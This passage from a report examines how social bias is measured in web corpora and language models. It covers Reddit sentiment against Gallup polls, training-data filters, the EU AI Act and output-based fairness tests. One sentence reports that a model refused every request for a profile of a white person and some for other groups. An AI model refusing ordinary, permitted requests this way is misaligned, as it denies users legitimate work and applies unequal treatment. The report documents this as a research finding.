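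Trends over time can greatly change a correlation. In the same team's data, the monthly number of Reddit posts about sexuality correlated at −0.68 with Google searches on the topic, because Reddit was growing while searches declined. When the team divided the number of posts by Reddit's total traffic, the correlation became +0.63. Shared trends may also have inflated the correlation between Bommasani and Liang's measure and women's employment, which was 0.83 across the decades of the twentieth century but 0.42 across professions in a single year.

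One way to remove a steady trend is to correlate the yearly changes in the two series. For tone and support, this correlation was −.08, with an interval from −.55 to .43. In years when support rose more than usual, the tone of posts did not tend to improve more than usual.

That is not strong evidence against the measure, because Gallup's yearly changes are mostly noise. Its 2026 poll had a sample of 1,001 adults and a margin of error of 4 percentage points, according to Axios' *Republican support for marriage equality, LGBTQ+ rights sinks* (2026). The margin for the difference between two such polls is

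√(4² + 4²) ≈ 5.7 points

If the earlier polls were about as large, only one of the 16 yearly changes clearly exceeds its margin of error, the nine-point rise in support from 2010 to 2011. Support also fell by six points from 2007 to 2008, but Gallup asked only half its sample in 2008, which widens the margin. Even a perfect measure of public opinion might correlate only weakly with changes this noisy.

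The timing is a bigger problem. Support rose by 27 points between 2009 and 2018 but only four between 2018 and 2023, whereas Hemmatian and colleagues found the sharpest improvement in tone in the later period. Reddit may have followed public opinion with a long delay, or something else, such as new users or stricter moderation, may have improved the tone.

The comparison also doesn't test a measure of bias, because the team averaged all posts about sexuality, including those about straight people, rather than measuring the gap between two groups. The result supports only the more modest claim that Reddit posts about sexuality became more positive over roughly the period in which Americans came to accept same-sex marriage. This gives some reason to trust the score for changes over a decade or more, but no reason to use it to track opinion from year to year.

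A reversal in public opinion would make a better test, and one may have begun. Gallup's *Same-Sex Relations, Marriage Still Supported by Most in U.S.* reports 69% support for same-sex marriage in 2024 and describes this as statistically similar to the 71% record. Gallup (2026) reports 65%. If posts also became less positive after 2023, a shared upward trend could not explain the match. But the corpus ends in 2023, and the Reddit archives it came from are no longer publicly distributed.

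Researchers could instead compare states, using surveys large enough to estimate opinion in each. If, within a single year, posts were more positive in states with more support, a trend over time could not be the reason. Hemmatian and colleagues estimate a home state for only about 5% of their 30 million users, but that is still about 1.5 million people.

### From text to attitudes

Even if every post is labelled accurately, the share of hostile posts can differ from the share of hostile people in a survey, because a few users may write most of the posts. Suppose 5 of 100 users dislike a group and write 100 hostile posts each, while the other 95 write 5 friendly posts each. Then 51% of the posts are hostile, but only 5% of the users are. Hemmatian and colleagues' corpus averages 17.5 posts per author and gives each author a permanent anonymous number, so a researcher can average each person's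 posts first and then average across people.

Results from Reddit describe its users, who are younger than the public. In Gallup's 2026 poll, 78% of adults under 35 supported same-sex marriage, compared with 52% of those aged 55 or over. Weighting users by age would help if researchers knew their ages, but it could not recover the views of people who never post.

Moderation can create a gap between two groups if it removes hostile posts about one more often than hostile posts about the other. Suppose 20% of the posts about each group are hostile, and moderators delete half of the hostile posts about the first group but only a tenth of those about the second. Then 11% of the remaining posts about the first group are hostile, compared with 18% for the second.

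People also repeat views they reject. "My uncle thinks gay couples are disgusting, and I've stopped visiting him" is negative in tone, but its writer supports gay couples. Such posts may have affected the comparison with Gallup. The tone was most negative in 2008, the year Californians voted on Proposition 8, a ban on same-sex marriage. Around that vote, California users' posts about sexuality rose to more than eight times their usual number. Many could have come from people angry about the ban, in which case support for same-sex marriage would have lowered the score.

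Labelling stance instead of sentiment would avoid some of these mistakes. Nasuto, Iacus and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models identify immigration attitudes in online discourse regardless of language*, trained a small Llama model to sort tweets into pro-immigration, anti-immigration, neutral and unrelated. They estimate that it could label more than 10 billion tweets for about $2,900, so cost is no longer a good reason to use sentiment instead. But a stance towards immigration policy is not the same as an attitude towards immigrants, and stance labels don't correct for prolific users or deleted posts. The most direct test would be to survey a few thousand consenting users and compare their answers with their posts.

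### Checks to report

Few studies could run every check below, but several, such as counting each author once, need no new data. Among the checks that do, collecting human labels for each group should come first, because an error in the sentiment labels affects every later comparison.

| Check | Failure it would catch |
|---|---|
| State what unbiased text would look like | Calling a difference bias when the chosen standard would lead one to expect it |
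| Label the same passages again with another prompt and another model | A gap that depends on one model or one choice of words |
| Compare the model with human labels for each group, and report how well the annotators agree | A gap that comes from the model's errors, or a standard too unreliable to reveal them |
| Compare labels from members of the group with labels from a general sample | A gap that only one set of readers sees |
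| Compare passages on the same subject, and score passages on that subject that mention no group | A score that measures talk of illness or crime |
| Count each author once | A few prolific users who pass for the public |
| Label the stance in a sample of negative passages | Quoted views and sympathetic anger that count as hostility |
| Compare deletion rates for posts about each group, where an archive preserves deleted posts | A gap that moderators created |
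| Compare the score with surveys across places, or after removing the trend | Two series that match only because both rose |

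## Whether models repeat the sentiment of their training text

Auditors assume, with good reason, that negative text about a group produces a model that is negative about that group. Developers first train a language model to predict the next word of its training text (pre-training), and the model does best when its predictions match the frequencies in that text. If 30% of the sentences that begin "The Arab man was" continue negatively, a model that had learned those sentences perfectly would also continue them negatively 30% of the time.

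A model's prediction of the next word depends on all the text before it. A model relies mostly on patterns from news when it continues a news report and on patterns from forums when it continues a forum post, so the sentiment of either continuation may differ from the average for the whole corpus. Developers also train most models further before releasing them. Only experiments can show whether a sentiment gap in a corpus reappears in a model.

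### Models that resemble surveys or corpora

The weakest evidence comes from a study that did not examine the training text. *Are Social Sentiments Inherent in LLMs?* (Tanaka, Sasano and Takeda, 2024) asked five models how one group feels about another, for example whether British people like Chinese people. It scored the replies with VADER and compared the scores with opinion polls. GPT-4's scores correlated with the polls at .62 across 42 pairs of nationalities, but at only .15 across 36 pairs of religious groups. For race there were only 12 pairs, and none of the models' correlations was statistically significant. Even the .62 correlation is weak evidence of a model's own sentiment, because a model can learn from the news that two nations dislike each other without becoming negative about either.

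*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* compares a model with the text it learned from. In C4, 73.2% of the sentiment words in paragraphs that mention "Jewish" are positive, compared with 65.7% for "Arab". The researchers then tested UnifiedQA, a question-answering model built on a model trained on C4. In a typical test, they described an Arab woman and a Jewish woman taking classes together and asked, "Who was a bad driver?" The description gives no evidence for either answer. Across 294,000 such questions about 15 ethnicities, some about good qualities and some about bad ones, "Jewish" was among the groups the model favoured most and "Arab" among the least.

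However, the comparison covers only two of the 15 groups. With a single pair, the corpus and the model would show a difference in the same direction half the time by chance. UnifiedQA's later training on question-answering data could also have contributed to the result. The team acknowledges that it has not shown a causal link.

Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, compared many more associations, using open models with public training text. Their test items are pairs of sentences such as "Italy is known for being full of lazy people" and the same sentence with "diligent". A model prefers the stereotype if it gives the first sentence a higher probability. To measure the same association in the training text, the team used pointwise mutual information (PMI):

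PMI(Italy, lazy) = log [chance of finding both words together / (chance of "Italy" × chance of "lazy")]

PMI is zero if the two words occur together as often as chance predicts, and positive if they do so more often. Suppose "Italy" appears near "lazy" twice as often as chance predicts and near "diligent" half as often as chance predicts. With base-2 logarithms, the PMIs are 1 and −1, and the corpus's bias towards the stereotype is the difference between them, 2.

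The model tended to prefer the stereotype more strongly in pairs with a larger difference in the corpus, even after the team controlled for word frequency and sentence length. The correlation was absent before training, was significant from step 2,000 onwards, and grew as the models learned to predict ordinary text. In the smallest OLMo 2 model, with one billion parameters, the preference for stereotypes rose most sharply in the first 7% of pre-training and then changed little. Given this timing, the models probably learn stereotypes in the same way as they learn the rest of the language. But the test measures stereotypes, which can be flattering, rather than sentiment.

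### Fine-tuning models on chosen text

A stronger test is to change the training text and see whether the sentiment of the model's output changes too. Wald and Pfahler (2023), in *Exposing Bias in Online Communities through Large-Scale Language Models*, fine-tuned copies of the 1.3-billion-parameter GPT-Neo model on posts from six online communities. They gave each copy 266 prompts about social groups, such as "What do you think about women?", collected 50 replies to each, and scored the replies with VADER. The table shows the average scores for three religious groups.

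| Group in the prompt | GPT-Neo before fine-tuning | Christian forum | Muslim forum | WallStreetBets (investing) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christians | .300 | .316 | .174 | −.059 |
| Jews | .236 | .225 | .141 | .078 |
| Muslims | .170 | .080 | .143 | −.066 |

Posts from the Christian forum widened the gap between Christians and Muslims from .13 to .24, and posts from the Muslim forum narrowed it to .03. All the copies started from the same model, so these differences must come from the posts or from chance.

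Wald and Pfahler present this as a way to study a community. A researcher can ask the model about any group without finding and labeling the passages that mention it. But they did not measure how the posts describe each group, so readers cannot check the model's answers against the text. The low score for Muslims might reflect hostility in the Christian forum, or only its discussion of gloomy subjects such as wars.

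The scores also reflect the model's existing associations and the sentiment tool's errors. Before fine-tuning, GPT-Neo's replies about rich people scored .42 higher than its replies about poor people, and fine-tuning on each of the six communities' posts reduced that gap. An analyst who looked only at the fine-tuned copies would wrongly attribute the remaining gap to the communities' posts. Part of the gap comes from the sentiment tool, because VADER gives "poor" a negative score and "rich" a positive one, and replies often repeat words from the prompt.

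In *Fine-Tuned LLMs are "Time Capsules" for Tracking Societal Bias Through Books*, Madhusudan, Morabito and colleagues (2025) used the method to look for historical change. They collected 593 bestselling novels published from 1950 to 2019, fine-tuned a separate copy of a model on each decade's novels, and had each copy complete sentences about people in particular roles. When the sentence was about someone defacing a monument, the Llama 3 copy trained on novels from the 1950s named Islam in 22% of its answers. The figures for the 1960s through the 2010s were 34%, 18%, 36%, 26%, 38% and 48%.

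The team links the rise from 26% to 38% in the 2000s to the attacks of 11 September 2001. But each figure is based on only 50 answers, so the margin of error for that 12-point rise is about 18 points. The 26-point difference between the first and last decades is less likely to be due to chance.

A fine-tuned model can also add to what is in its training text. When the copy trained on novels from the 1950s was asked about the chief executive of a company, 60% of its answers described a man and 8% a woman. Madhusudan and colleagues found that the term "CEO" did not occur in those novels, and they count it as an advantage that their method can answer questions about roles the books never mention. The answers may reflect how the novels portray other powerful men, but they may also come from Llama's pre-training. A researcher who wants to know what a corpus contains would do better to search it,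 and use a fine-tuned model to suggest what to search for.

### Removing text and training again

None of these experiments isolates the effect of negative text, because the communities' posts also differ in other ways. Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2023), in *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, came closer by removing from the training text only the sentences thought to cause the bias. They studied how models complete sentences that begin "We are" and "They are". Across 56 models, the odds of a positive sentence were 93% higher after "We are", and the odds of a negative one were 115% higher after "They are". In human sentences from four web corpora, the figures were 68% and 69%.

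The team then fine-tuned several smaller models on tweets by American Republicans and Democrats. Before fine-tuning, the odds of a negative sentence were 82% higher after "They are" than after "We are". After fine-tuning, the odds were 550% higher.

In the removal experiment, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 separately on different versions of the tweets. Removing half of the positive "we" sentences, half of the negative "they" sentences, or half of both reduced the biases only slightly. Removing all of both returned the biases to about the level of the original GPT-2, or below it. This is good evidence that the sentiment of the text caused the change, and it suggests that a filter has to remove nearly all of the negative text to have much effect.

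An auditor can't assume the result holds for Muslims or disabled people, because "they" could be anyone and in partisan tweets is usually the other party. The team also seems to have used the same kind of sentiment classifier to choose which sentences to remove and to score the output. If so, any hostility the classifier missed would have been neither removed nor counted in the score.

Fine-tuning also leaves the effects of pre-training in place. Training a model from scratch avoids this but takes a lot of computing time, so in *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*, Trhlik, Caines and Buttery (2026) used small models that learn from about 100 million words. Training one takes about 30 hours on a graphics processor, compared with more than 500 for BERT. In one experiment, they added a gender-reversed copy of every sentence containing a gendered word, which made the corpus 59% larger. The resulting model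 preferred stereotypes clearly less often.

As a control, they duplicated the same number of random sentences instead. This harmed the model's language ability about as much but reduced its bias only a little. The control matters because better models tend to be more biased on these tests (correlation .83 across nine small models), so damaging a model could by itself lower its measured bias. Removing toxic sentences, which make up about 3% of the corpus, also lowered bias more than removing the same number of non-toxic sentences.

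Larger experiments with whole sources of text have given less consistent results. Yahia and colleagues compared 25 one-billion-parameter models that differed only in their training text. They scored each model by the percentage of sentence pairs for which it preferred the stereotype, so 50% means no overall preference. Leaving out Reddit brought the gender score closer to 50% on both tests but moved the race score in opposite directions. On one test, keeping only the 10% of documents that a quality classifier ranked highest raised the overall score by 3.7 points for one corpus and lowered it by 1.9 points for another.

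Some of this is probably noise. Among ten smaller models that differed only in the random numbers used in training, the overall scores had a standard deviation of 1.2 points on one test and 0.8 on the other. Two models trained on identical text would therefore often differ by one or two points, and many of the 25 models differed by that much. Scores for single types of bias were noisier, and the score for physical appearance varied by 19 points. Dropping Reddit is a poor test of what happens when the share of negative text falls, because it removes friendly and neutral posts along with hostile ones.

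A model that shows less bias on sentence pairs may not write less biased text. *How Does Differential Privacy Affect Social Bias in LLMs?* (2026) tested a training method that limits how much a model can learn from any single text. The method reduced models' preference for stereotypes when they scored ready-made sentences, but it did not consistently reduce bias in the text they generated.

The evidence supports a weak form of the auditors' assumption. Changing the training text can change a model's bias, and removing the right sentences can reduce it. These studies don't show how large a gap in a web corpus must be to produce a noticeable gap in a large model, or whether a gap in regard has the same effect as a stereotype.

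### What a cap on negative regard would remove

The proposal by Udagawa and colleagues to limit negative sentences to 1% for every group is more drastic than it may sound. Suppose 20 of every 100 sentences about white people are negative, roughly the share they found in Common Crawl. If x negative sentences remain after filtering,

x / (80 + x) = 0.01, so x ≈ 0.8

The filter would keep about one negative sentence in 25. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, only removal on that scale made a difference, so the filter might well work.

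Filtering out sentences labeled negative would work better on some associations than on others. The chance that a sentence about white people contains "racists" fell to 18% of its former value, while the chance that a sentence about Arabs contains "terrorist" fell only to 46%. At least a third of the Arab sentences with "terrorist" must therefore have had neutral or positive labels, perhaps because they describe Arab victims of terrorism or object to the stereotype. The two words would still often appear together in the filtered training text.

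Udagawa and colleagues argue that their method can distinguish harmful associations from harmless ones. It keeps a sentence labeled neutral, which says that not every white person is racist. But their example of a sentence it may cut reports the assault by three white men. If the report is true, removing this unflattering sentence about white people also removes evidence of racism and makes the corpus less accurate.

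The cap could mostly remove text about what happened to victims. If a corpus had 300 everyday sentences about white people and 100 reports of white attackers with Black victims, the cap would keep only three of the reports, and the other 97 would also disappear from the text about Black people. A model trained on the rest might underestimate how common such attacks are, or treat a user's account of one as implausible. Nobody has tested this, but *What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2025) cites an earlier experiment in which removing toxic text from the training data made models worse at recognising toxicity. Filtering could therefore also produce worse labelling models.

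Swapping the groups, as Trhlik and colleagues did with gender, is not a good alternative for news, because changing "white" to "Asian" in a report of an assault would balance the corpus but create a false accusation. A filter could instead remove text in which the writer is hostile to a group, such as "I hate Latinos", and keep the crime report. Developers already use similar filters, but audits show that they easily remove the wrong text.

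To find out whether the cap is worth its drawbacks, researchers could train one small model on the balanced text and another on the original corpus with the same number of sentences removed at random. Based on the figures Trhlik and colleagues report, the two runs would take about 60 hours on a graphics processor. The researchers could then test both models' sentiment towards each group and their knowledge of documented cases of discrimination. Large models might behave differently, but the results would be more informative than the word counts available now.

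### Whose text filters discard

C4's developers removed every document that contained a word from a list of "bad" words, most of them sexual or offensive. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* found that only 31% of the discarded documents belonged to clusters that were largely about sex. Other clusters were about medicine, science, law and politics. The filter was more likely to remove documents that mentioned a sexual orientation than those that mentioned a race or ethnicity. In a sample of 50 discarded documents that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay", 22% of those with "lesbian" and 36% of those with "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual.

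A filter meant to protect Black readers from abuse can also remove much of what Black people write. The list removed 42% of the documents that a dialect classifier identified as African American English and 32% of those it identified as Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those it identified as White-aligned English. The classifier was trained on tweets, so it may have misjudged many web pages, but the difference is large. After filtering, African American English made up 0.07% of the documents.

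Stranisci and Hardmeier compared seven filters on English pages from Common Crawl. They searched the pages for mentions of people who have Wikipedia articles, grouped the people by gender and origin, and counted how many mentions each filter removed. "Post-colonial" here includes people from formerly colonised countries and minorities such as African Americans. The table shows four of the filters.

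| Filter | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of mostly sexual words | 2.3% | 1.6% | 4.2% | 3.0% |
| Toxicity classifier (fastText) | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.7% |
| Similarity to Wikipedia | 15.1% | 17.2% | 12.7% | 11.2% |
| Similarity to pages linked from Reddit | 44.6% | 42.6% | 33.1% | 33.4% |

The harm filters (the word list and the toxicity classifier) removed mentions of women more often than mentions of men. This was partly due to subject matter, since pornographic actor was the most common occupation among the Western women whose mentions they removed. The two quality filters, which keep documents that resemble a trusted source, removed mentions of men more often. They also removed far more text, so a developer who used both types might end up with a larger share of women than in the raw crawl. The quality filters could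 not replace the harm filters, because they kept most of the sentences that the harm filters flagged.

Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) looked at more groups in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*. The list of sexual words flagged 76.8% of sentences that mention transgender people and 48.5% of those that mention cisgender people. The figures were 61.4% for women and 47.3% for men.

The team calculated these percentages only from sentences that at least one of four filters had flagged, not from all web text. This can create a difference between groups where none exists. Suppose the word list flags 10 of every 1,000 sentences about each of two groups. If the other filters flag 10 different sentences about the first group and none about the second, the word list's rate will be 50% for the first group and 100% for the second, although it flags both equally often. The rates for all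 sentences would be a better guide to what a model loses.

The study's human judgments are a better guide to what is worth keeping. Two linguistics students read 500 sentences and decided whether to remove each one. They would have kept 88.5% of the sentences that the filters flagged, including one about the reception of a Black woman who sang about sex in the early 1970s. In 16 cases, one reason for keeping a sentence was that it gave first-person testimony about hate. The team chose many of the sentences because the systems disagreed on them, so 88.5% probably overstates the filters' usual error rate, and two students can't represent the groups concerned. Still, the result suggests that a developer should have people read a sample of the discarded text, especially text that describes discrimination, before training on the rest.

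### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires providers to examine their data for bias, but mainly for systems it classes as high-risk. These include systems for selecting job applicants, deciding school admissions and assessing creditworthiness, as well as some AI in products such as medical devices. Article 10 requires providers of these systems to examine their training, validation and test data for biases that are likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits. They must also take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and reduce those biases, and the data must be sufficiently representative for the system's purpose.

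These duties do not apply yet because the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk systems. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reported the delay. The rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed areas such as hiring and education, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers.

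Article 10 sets no limit on differences in sentiment or regard. A hiring system could pass a sentiment test and still reject qualified women, so a provider would need to examine the biases that matter for hiring. An audit of web text could help with this but would not be enough on its own.

Developers of general-purpose models, which learn from web corpora, have a lighter duty. Annex XI of the Act requires them to document where their training data came from, how they selected it and, where applicable, how they looked for identifiable biases. They must give this documentation to the authorities on request, but they do not have to balance the text. Developers of free and open-source models are exempt from this documentation duty unless the model poses what the Act calls systemic risk.

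A company that builds a hiring system on someone else's model may therefore be able to examine its own fine-tuning data but not the web text the model was trained on. Public documentation is unlikely to help. Stranisci and Hardmeier surveyed 55 technical reports on language models and datasets and found that most developers had not released what others would need to reproduce their filtering.

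## Judging the fairness of model outputs by their sentiment

A company that cannot inspect a model's training text can still test the model's outputs for bias. In the standard test, the tester gives the model prompts that differ only in the group they name, collects many answers for each group, and uses a labelling model to score them for sentiment or regard. If the answers about one group are more negative, the tester concludes that the model is biased against that group.

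Sheng and colleagues developed a measure called regard in 2019 to judge the fairness of model outputs, using only 60 prompts. BOLD, a 2021 test, uses more than 23,000 sentence openings from Wikipedia. *ROBBIE* (Esiobu, Tan and colleagues, 2023) combined six sets of prompts and extended Sheng's templates to more than 700 identity terms, with openings such as "The Catholic grandmother worked as".

Each model also gets a single bias score that sums up its results for hundreds of groups, but this score can mislead. A group counts towards the score unless the top of its 95% confidence interval is below the model's average rate of negative output. The top of a confidence interval is nearly always above the true rate, so a model that treated every group identically would score close to 100%, the worst possible result. The real models' overall scores, from 58% to 83%, are therefore hard to interpret.

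Researchers still use the basic test. In *From Minds to Models*, Guidetti and Ryan (2026) gave three older OpenAI models 14 requests, such as "Describe a brave leader", and repeated each request with one of eight racial groups named and with none. On a scale from −1 to 1, the average sentiment of the answers was 0.60 for European, 0.28 for Indigenous Australian and 0.27 for Middle Eastern subjects, and 0.35 when the request named no race. The effect of race was barely significant in one analysis (p = .042) and not significant in another (p = .145). With 42 answers per group, the margin of error for a gap between two groups is about 0.21, so the study could detect only a large bias.

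### Stereotypes with a pleasant tone

A larger sample would not help if the bias had no effect on tone. For *Measuring Stereotype and Deviation Biases in Large Language Models* (2025), Wang, Brignac and colleagues asked four models from 2024 to write 200-word profiles of people that included each person's job, religion and politics. Some prompts named a group, as in "a Hispanic man", and others gave only a first name that suggested one. The table shows GPT-4o mini's profiles when the prompt named the group.

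| Group | Median sentiment (−1 to 1) | Most common job | Most common religion |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 0.08 | Software engineer (30%) | Christian (100%) |
| Black | 0.14 | Community organiser (64%) | Christian (100%) |
| Hispanic | 0.11 | Community organiser (48%) | Christian (100%) |
| Asian | 0.11 | Software engineer (92%) | Buddhist (98%) |

The Hispanic and Asian profiles have the same median sentiment, so a sentiment test would detect no difference in how the model treats the two groups. But the model made nearly every Asian person a Buddhist software engineer. This stereotype is flattering, because the job is well paid and respected, so a test of regard probably wouldn't detect it either. It still misrepresents the many Asian people who do other work, and it could lead a model to steer an Asian teenager towards programming when they ask for career advice.

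With first names alone, the median sentiment for the four racial groups ranged only from 0.12 to 0.15. Religion varied far more, as GPT-4o mini made 80% of the people with "white" names Jewish and 46% of those with "Black" names Muslim. The choice of names may explain part of this. They came from a list of the New York baby names most specific to each group, and some of the "white" ones may be common mainly in Jewish families.

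Wang and colleagues describe the sentiment differences between names as small. Profiles of women scored 0.03 higher than profiles of men on a scale from −1 to 1. That gap is tiny relative to the scale, but it is about three quarters of a standard deviation because nearly all the profiles had a similar tone. Neither figure measures differences in the jobs the model gave to women and men.

Praise can follow a stereotype. In *Investigating Gender Bias in LLM-Generated Stories via Psychological Stereotypes* (2025), positive traits tended to make characters more likely to be women in all but one model, even when the traits were stereotypically male. The study links this to the psychological finding that people tend to see women more positively than men.

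Sentiment scores also miss differences in how often a model refuses, because a refusal leaves no profile to score. When the prompt named a race, Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused every request for a profile of a white person, 50% of those for Black people and 4% of those for Hispanic people.

### Counting stereotypes in stories

In *StereoTales*, Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues (2026) counted which traits models put together and ignored tone. Each prompt asked for a short story and fixed one fact about the main character, such as a low income or a job in finance. The team combined 79 of these facts with 36 situations, such as a job interview, and native speakers translated everything into ten languages. Twenty-three models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, wrote more than 650,000 stories. Three language models then extracted the character's other traits from each story.

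The team measured each association by its lift:

lift(finance, Jewish) = share of finance workers who are Jewish / share of all characters who are Jewish

A lift of 1 means no association. For characters in business, finance or law, the lift for being Jewish was 8.8, so if 1% of all characters were Jewish, about 9% of those in these fields would be. The association appeared in 12 of the 23 models.

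With the languages pooled, 784 associations were statistically significant and had a lift of at least 2. The team then asked 247 people in Britain to rate, from 1 to 5, whether each association reinforced a harmful stereotype. About eight people rated each one. The team counted the 118 associations (15%) with a median rating of 4 or higher as harmful. Each of the 23 models produced at least 20 of these. All of them tended to give non-binary characters jobs in the arts, and ten tended to make rich characters Jewish. A story about a talented non-binary painter or a successful Jewish lawyer can be entirely positive, and no single story is evidence of bias, so the pattern can be found only by counting across thousands of stories.

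The minimum lift of 2 probably excludes some stereotypes about common traits. Le Jeune and colleagues report that GPT-5.4 made about 60% of its characters women. Even if every secretary in its stories were a woman, the lift would be only 1 / 0.6 ≈ 1.7, which is below the minimum. This may be why only six models appeared to link administrative jobs with women.

Testing only in English would also miss many harmful associations. About half of a typical model's harmful associations appeared in no more than two of the ten languages. The link between rural life and illiteracy, for example, appeared almost only in languages the team associates with developing countries.

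The 23 models rated the same associations for harm, and their average ratings correlated with people's at 0.62. The models rated stereotypes about age, education, income, religion and immigration, among others, as less harmful than people did, by 0.13 to 0.31 points. They rated gender stereotypes as more harmful, by 0.12 points. Le Jeune and colleagues point out that gender has long been a focus of fairness research, so developers may have trained models to be especially careful about it. The British raters, 90% of whom were white, are not a neutral standard either.

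When the ratings were reduced to "harmful" or "harmless", models agreed with people 77% of the time on average, ranging from 61% for GPT-5 Nano to 85% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. However, people had judged 85% of the associations harmless, so a program that called everything harmless would have done about as well as the best model.

### Gaps that the labelling model hides or invents

A labelling model that shares the tested model's bias can hide a real gap in sentiment between groups. For example, a labelling model trained on similar text might fail to label many negative stories about poor families as negative, and the tested model could then pass the fairness test.

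StereoTales suggests this could happen. Education, employment and income were among the traits for which models produced the most harmful associations and most underrated the harm. Rating harm is a different task from labelling regard, so the evidence is indirect.

Some testers have a model score its own output. Prama, Zimmerman and colleagues (2025), in *Us-vs-Them bias in Large Language Models*, had five models complete "We are" and "They are", the same openings Hu and colleagues used, and had GPT-4.1 score the sentences from 0 to 100 for favouritism or hostility. GPT-4.1 was one of the five, and it gave its own "We are" sentences the highest average score for favouritism, 84.8. Its scores differed from people's by 12.6 points on average. Comparing its scores with people's separately for each model would show whether GPT-4.1 scores its own sentences differently.

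Switching to another company's model to score the outputs may not avoid bias, because models share some biases. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) tested how 19 models rate text whose dialect hints at the writer's race. All 19 rated such text as angrier and less professional. If a chatbot adopts a user's dialect, any of these models might score its answers as less friendly than the same answers in standard English.

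The labelling model can also create a false gap if the group term itself changes the score, as "White" did for many models in template tests. GPT-4o mini's profiles of white people had a median sentiment of 0.13 when the prompt gave only a name and 0.08 when it said "white". GPT-4o mini may have written less warmly in the second case, or the word itself may have lowered the score. Scoring the profiles again without the group terms would help separate these two effects.

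### Comparing two answers for a specific harm

Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024) avoided some of these problems in *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, a study of OpenAI's own models. They tested whether ChatGPT treats users differently because of their names, which it can store between conversations. They generated new answers to about 1.1 million real requests as if the user had, for example, a typical woman's or man's name.

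One request was "suggest 5 simple projects for ece", where "ece" can mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. How often ChatGPT interpreted it each way depended on whether the user was called Ashley or Anthony. A list of teaching projects and a list of engineering projects can be equally positive, so a sentiment score would not detect the difference. GPT-4o instead assessed whether giving one answer to a woman and the other to a man would be a harmful stereotype.

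Answers also vary by chance, so the team subtracted the pairs that reverse the stereotype:

net rate = share of pairs that fit the stereotype − share of pairs that reverse it

Suppose the model suggests teaching projects to 60% of women and 40% of men, and engineering projects to the rest. In a random pair of one woman and one man, the chance that the woman gets teaching and the man gets engineering is 0.6 × 0.6 = 36%. The chance of the reverse is 0.4 × 0.4 = 16%. The net rate is 36% minus 16%, or 20 percentage points, which equals the difference between 60% and 40%. If names made no difference, the net rate would be zero.

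Both answers respond to the same request, so differences in what the groups ask about cannot create a gap. The team also hid which group had received each answer. In early trials, when the team revealed the groups, GPT-4o labeled almost any difference harmful, and often did so again after the team swapped the groups.

For gender, the net rate was below 0.1% in random English chats for all six models. Rates were higher on open-ended tasks. In story writing, GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate exceeded 2%, while the newer models stayed below 1% on every task.

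The team also tested versions of four models from before reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that rewards preferred answers. On 19 tasks, many of which the team chose because they showed bias, the finished models' bias rates were roughly 8% to 37% of the earlier versions' rates. Training after a model has learned from web text can therefore remove much of the bias, at least the kind GPT-4o can detect.

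People checked GPT-4o's ratings on a small sample of public chats. The correlation with average human ratings was 0.86 for gender, but 0.75 for comparisons of Asian and white names, 0.67 for Black and white names, and only 0.34 for Hispanic and white names. The team's low reported rates for racial stereotypes are therefore less trustworthy than those for gender. Judge models from other companies were no better overall, though Llama 3.1 405B reached 0.69 on the Hispanic comparison.

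The method also misses any bias that a name doesn't trigger. Users from different groups write differently and ask about different things, and swapping names changes neither the writing style nor the topic.

Jeung, Jeon and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Still Exhibit Bias in Long Text*, compared what models wrote about different groups rather than how they answered people from those groups. They asked for essays on questions such as why men are better leaders than women, then reversed the groups. GPT-4o, again both judge and tested model, scored each essay from −1 (it argues for the other group) to 2 (it strongly favours the group that the question favours). Its own essays averaged 1.04 when the question favoured Black people over white people and 0.28 when it favoured white people over Black people. The difference of 0.76 measures favouritism directly, whereas a tone score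 could be the same for a polite refusal and a balanced essay. GPT-4o's scores matched 93.3% of the human labels, about as often as two people agreed.

Developers also use tests with fixed answers. According to Le Jeune and colleagues, Anthropic reported in 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 99.7% on BBQ, which asks questions that tempt a model to give a stereotyped answer. The same model still produced harmful associations in its stories. Within one study, *Redirected, Not Removed* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 had a stereotype score of 0.15 when continuing a passage and 0.91 when making decisions. Developers would do better to test the tasks that people will use the model for, as OpenAI did. OpenAI said its study had led it to add internal evaluations so that its teams could track these biases.

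### When equal sentiment is the wrong target

Equal sentiment is a sensible standard when nothing in the request justifies a difference. Two users who ask for help with the same spreadsheet should get equally friendly answers whatever their names are, and a story about a fictional dentist need not be sadder because the dentist is Muslim.

The standard can penalise accurate answers to factual questions. A truthful history of Indigenous Australians since 1788 has to describe massacres and the loss of their land, so it will probably be more negative than a history of Swiss watchmakers. A developer could close the gap by training the model to leave out the massacres, but that would wrong the people the test is meant to protect. Guidetti and Ryan acknowledge that sentiment scores cannot separate bias from the tone of the history that a prompt raises. This could affect even their friendly requests,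 since an account of a brave Indigenous leader may well describe the injustice the leader fought.

Measuring regard solves part of the problem, because an account of a massacre does not lower regard for the victims. It does rightly lower regard for the perpetrators, so equal regard is no better as a standard for history. It would be fairer to check the account against the historical record and to test whether the model's outputs are equally critical of similar acts by different groups.

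Comparing outputs with real statistics isn't enough to judge their fairness either. In StereoTales, people judged the link between low income and little schooling harmful, although the two often do go together. Whether a model should reproduce the link depends on the task. A model that always makes its poor characters uneducated reinforces a class prejudice, but a report on poverty should include the link.

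A developer could use these exceptions to dismiss any embarrassing gap in sentiment as a reflection of history. The developer can guard against this by deciding before the test which prompts call for facts and which leave the model free to invent. History alone would then not be enough to explain a gap on the prompts that allow invention.

### Sentiment as a screening test

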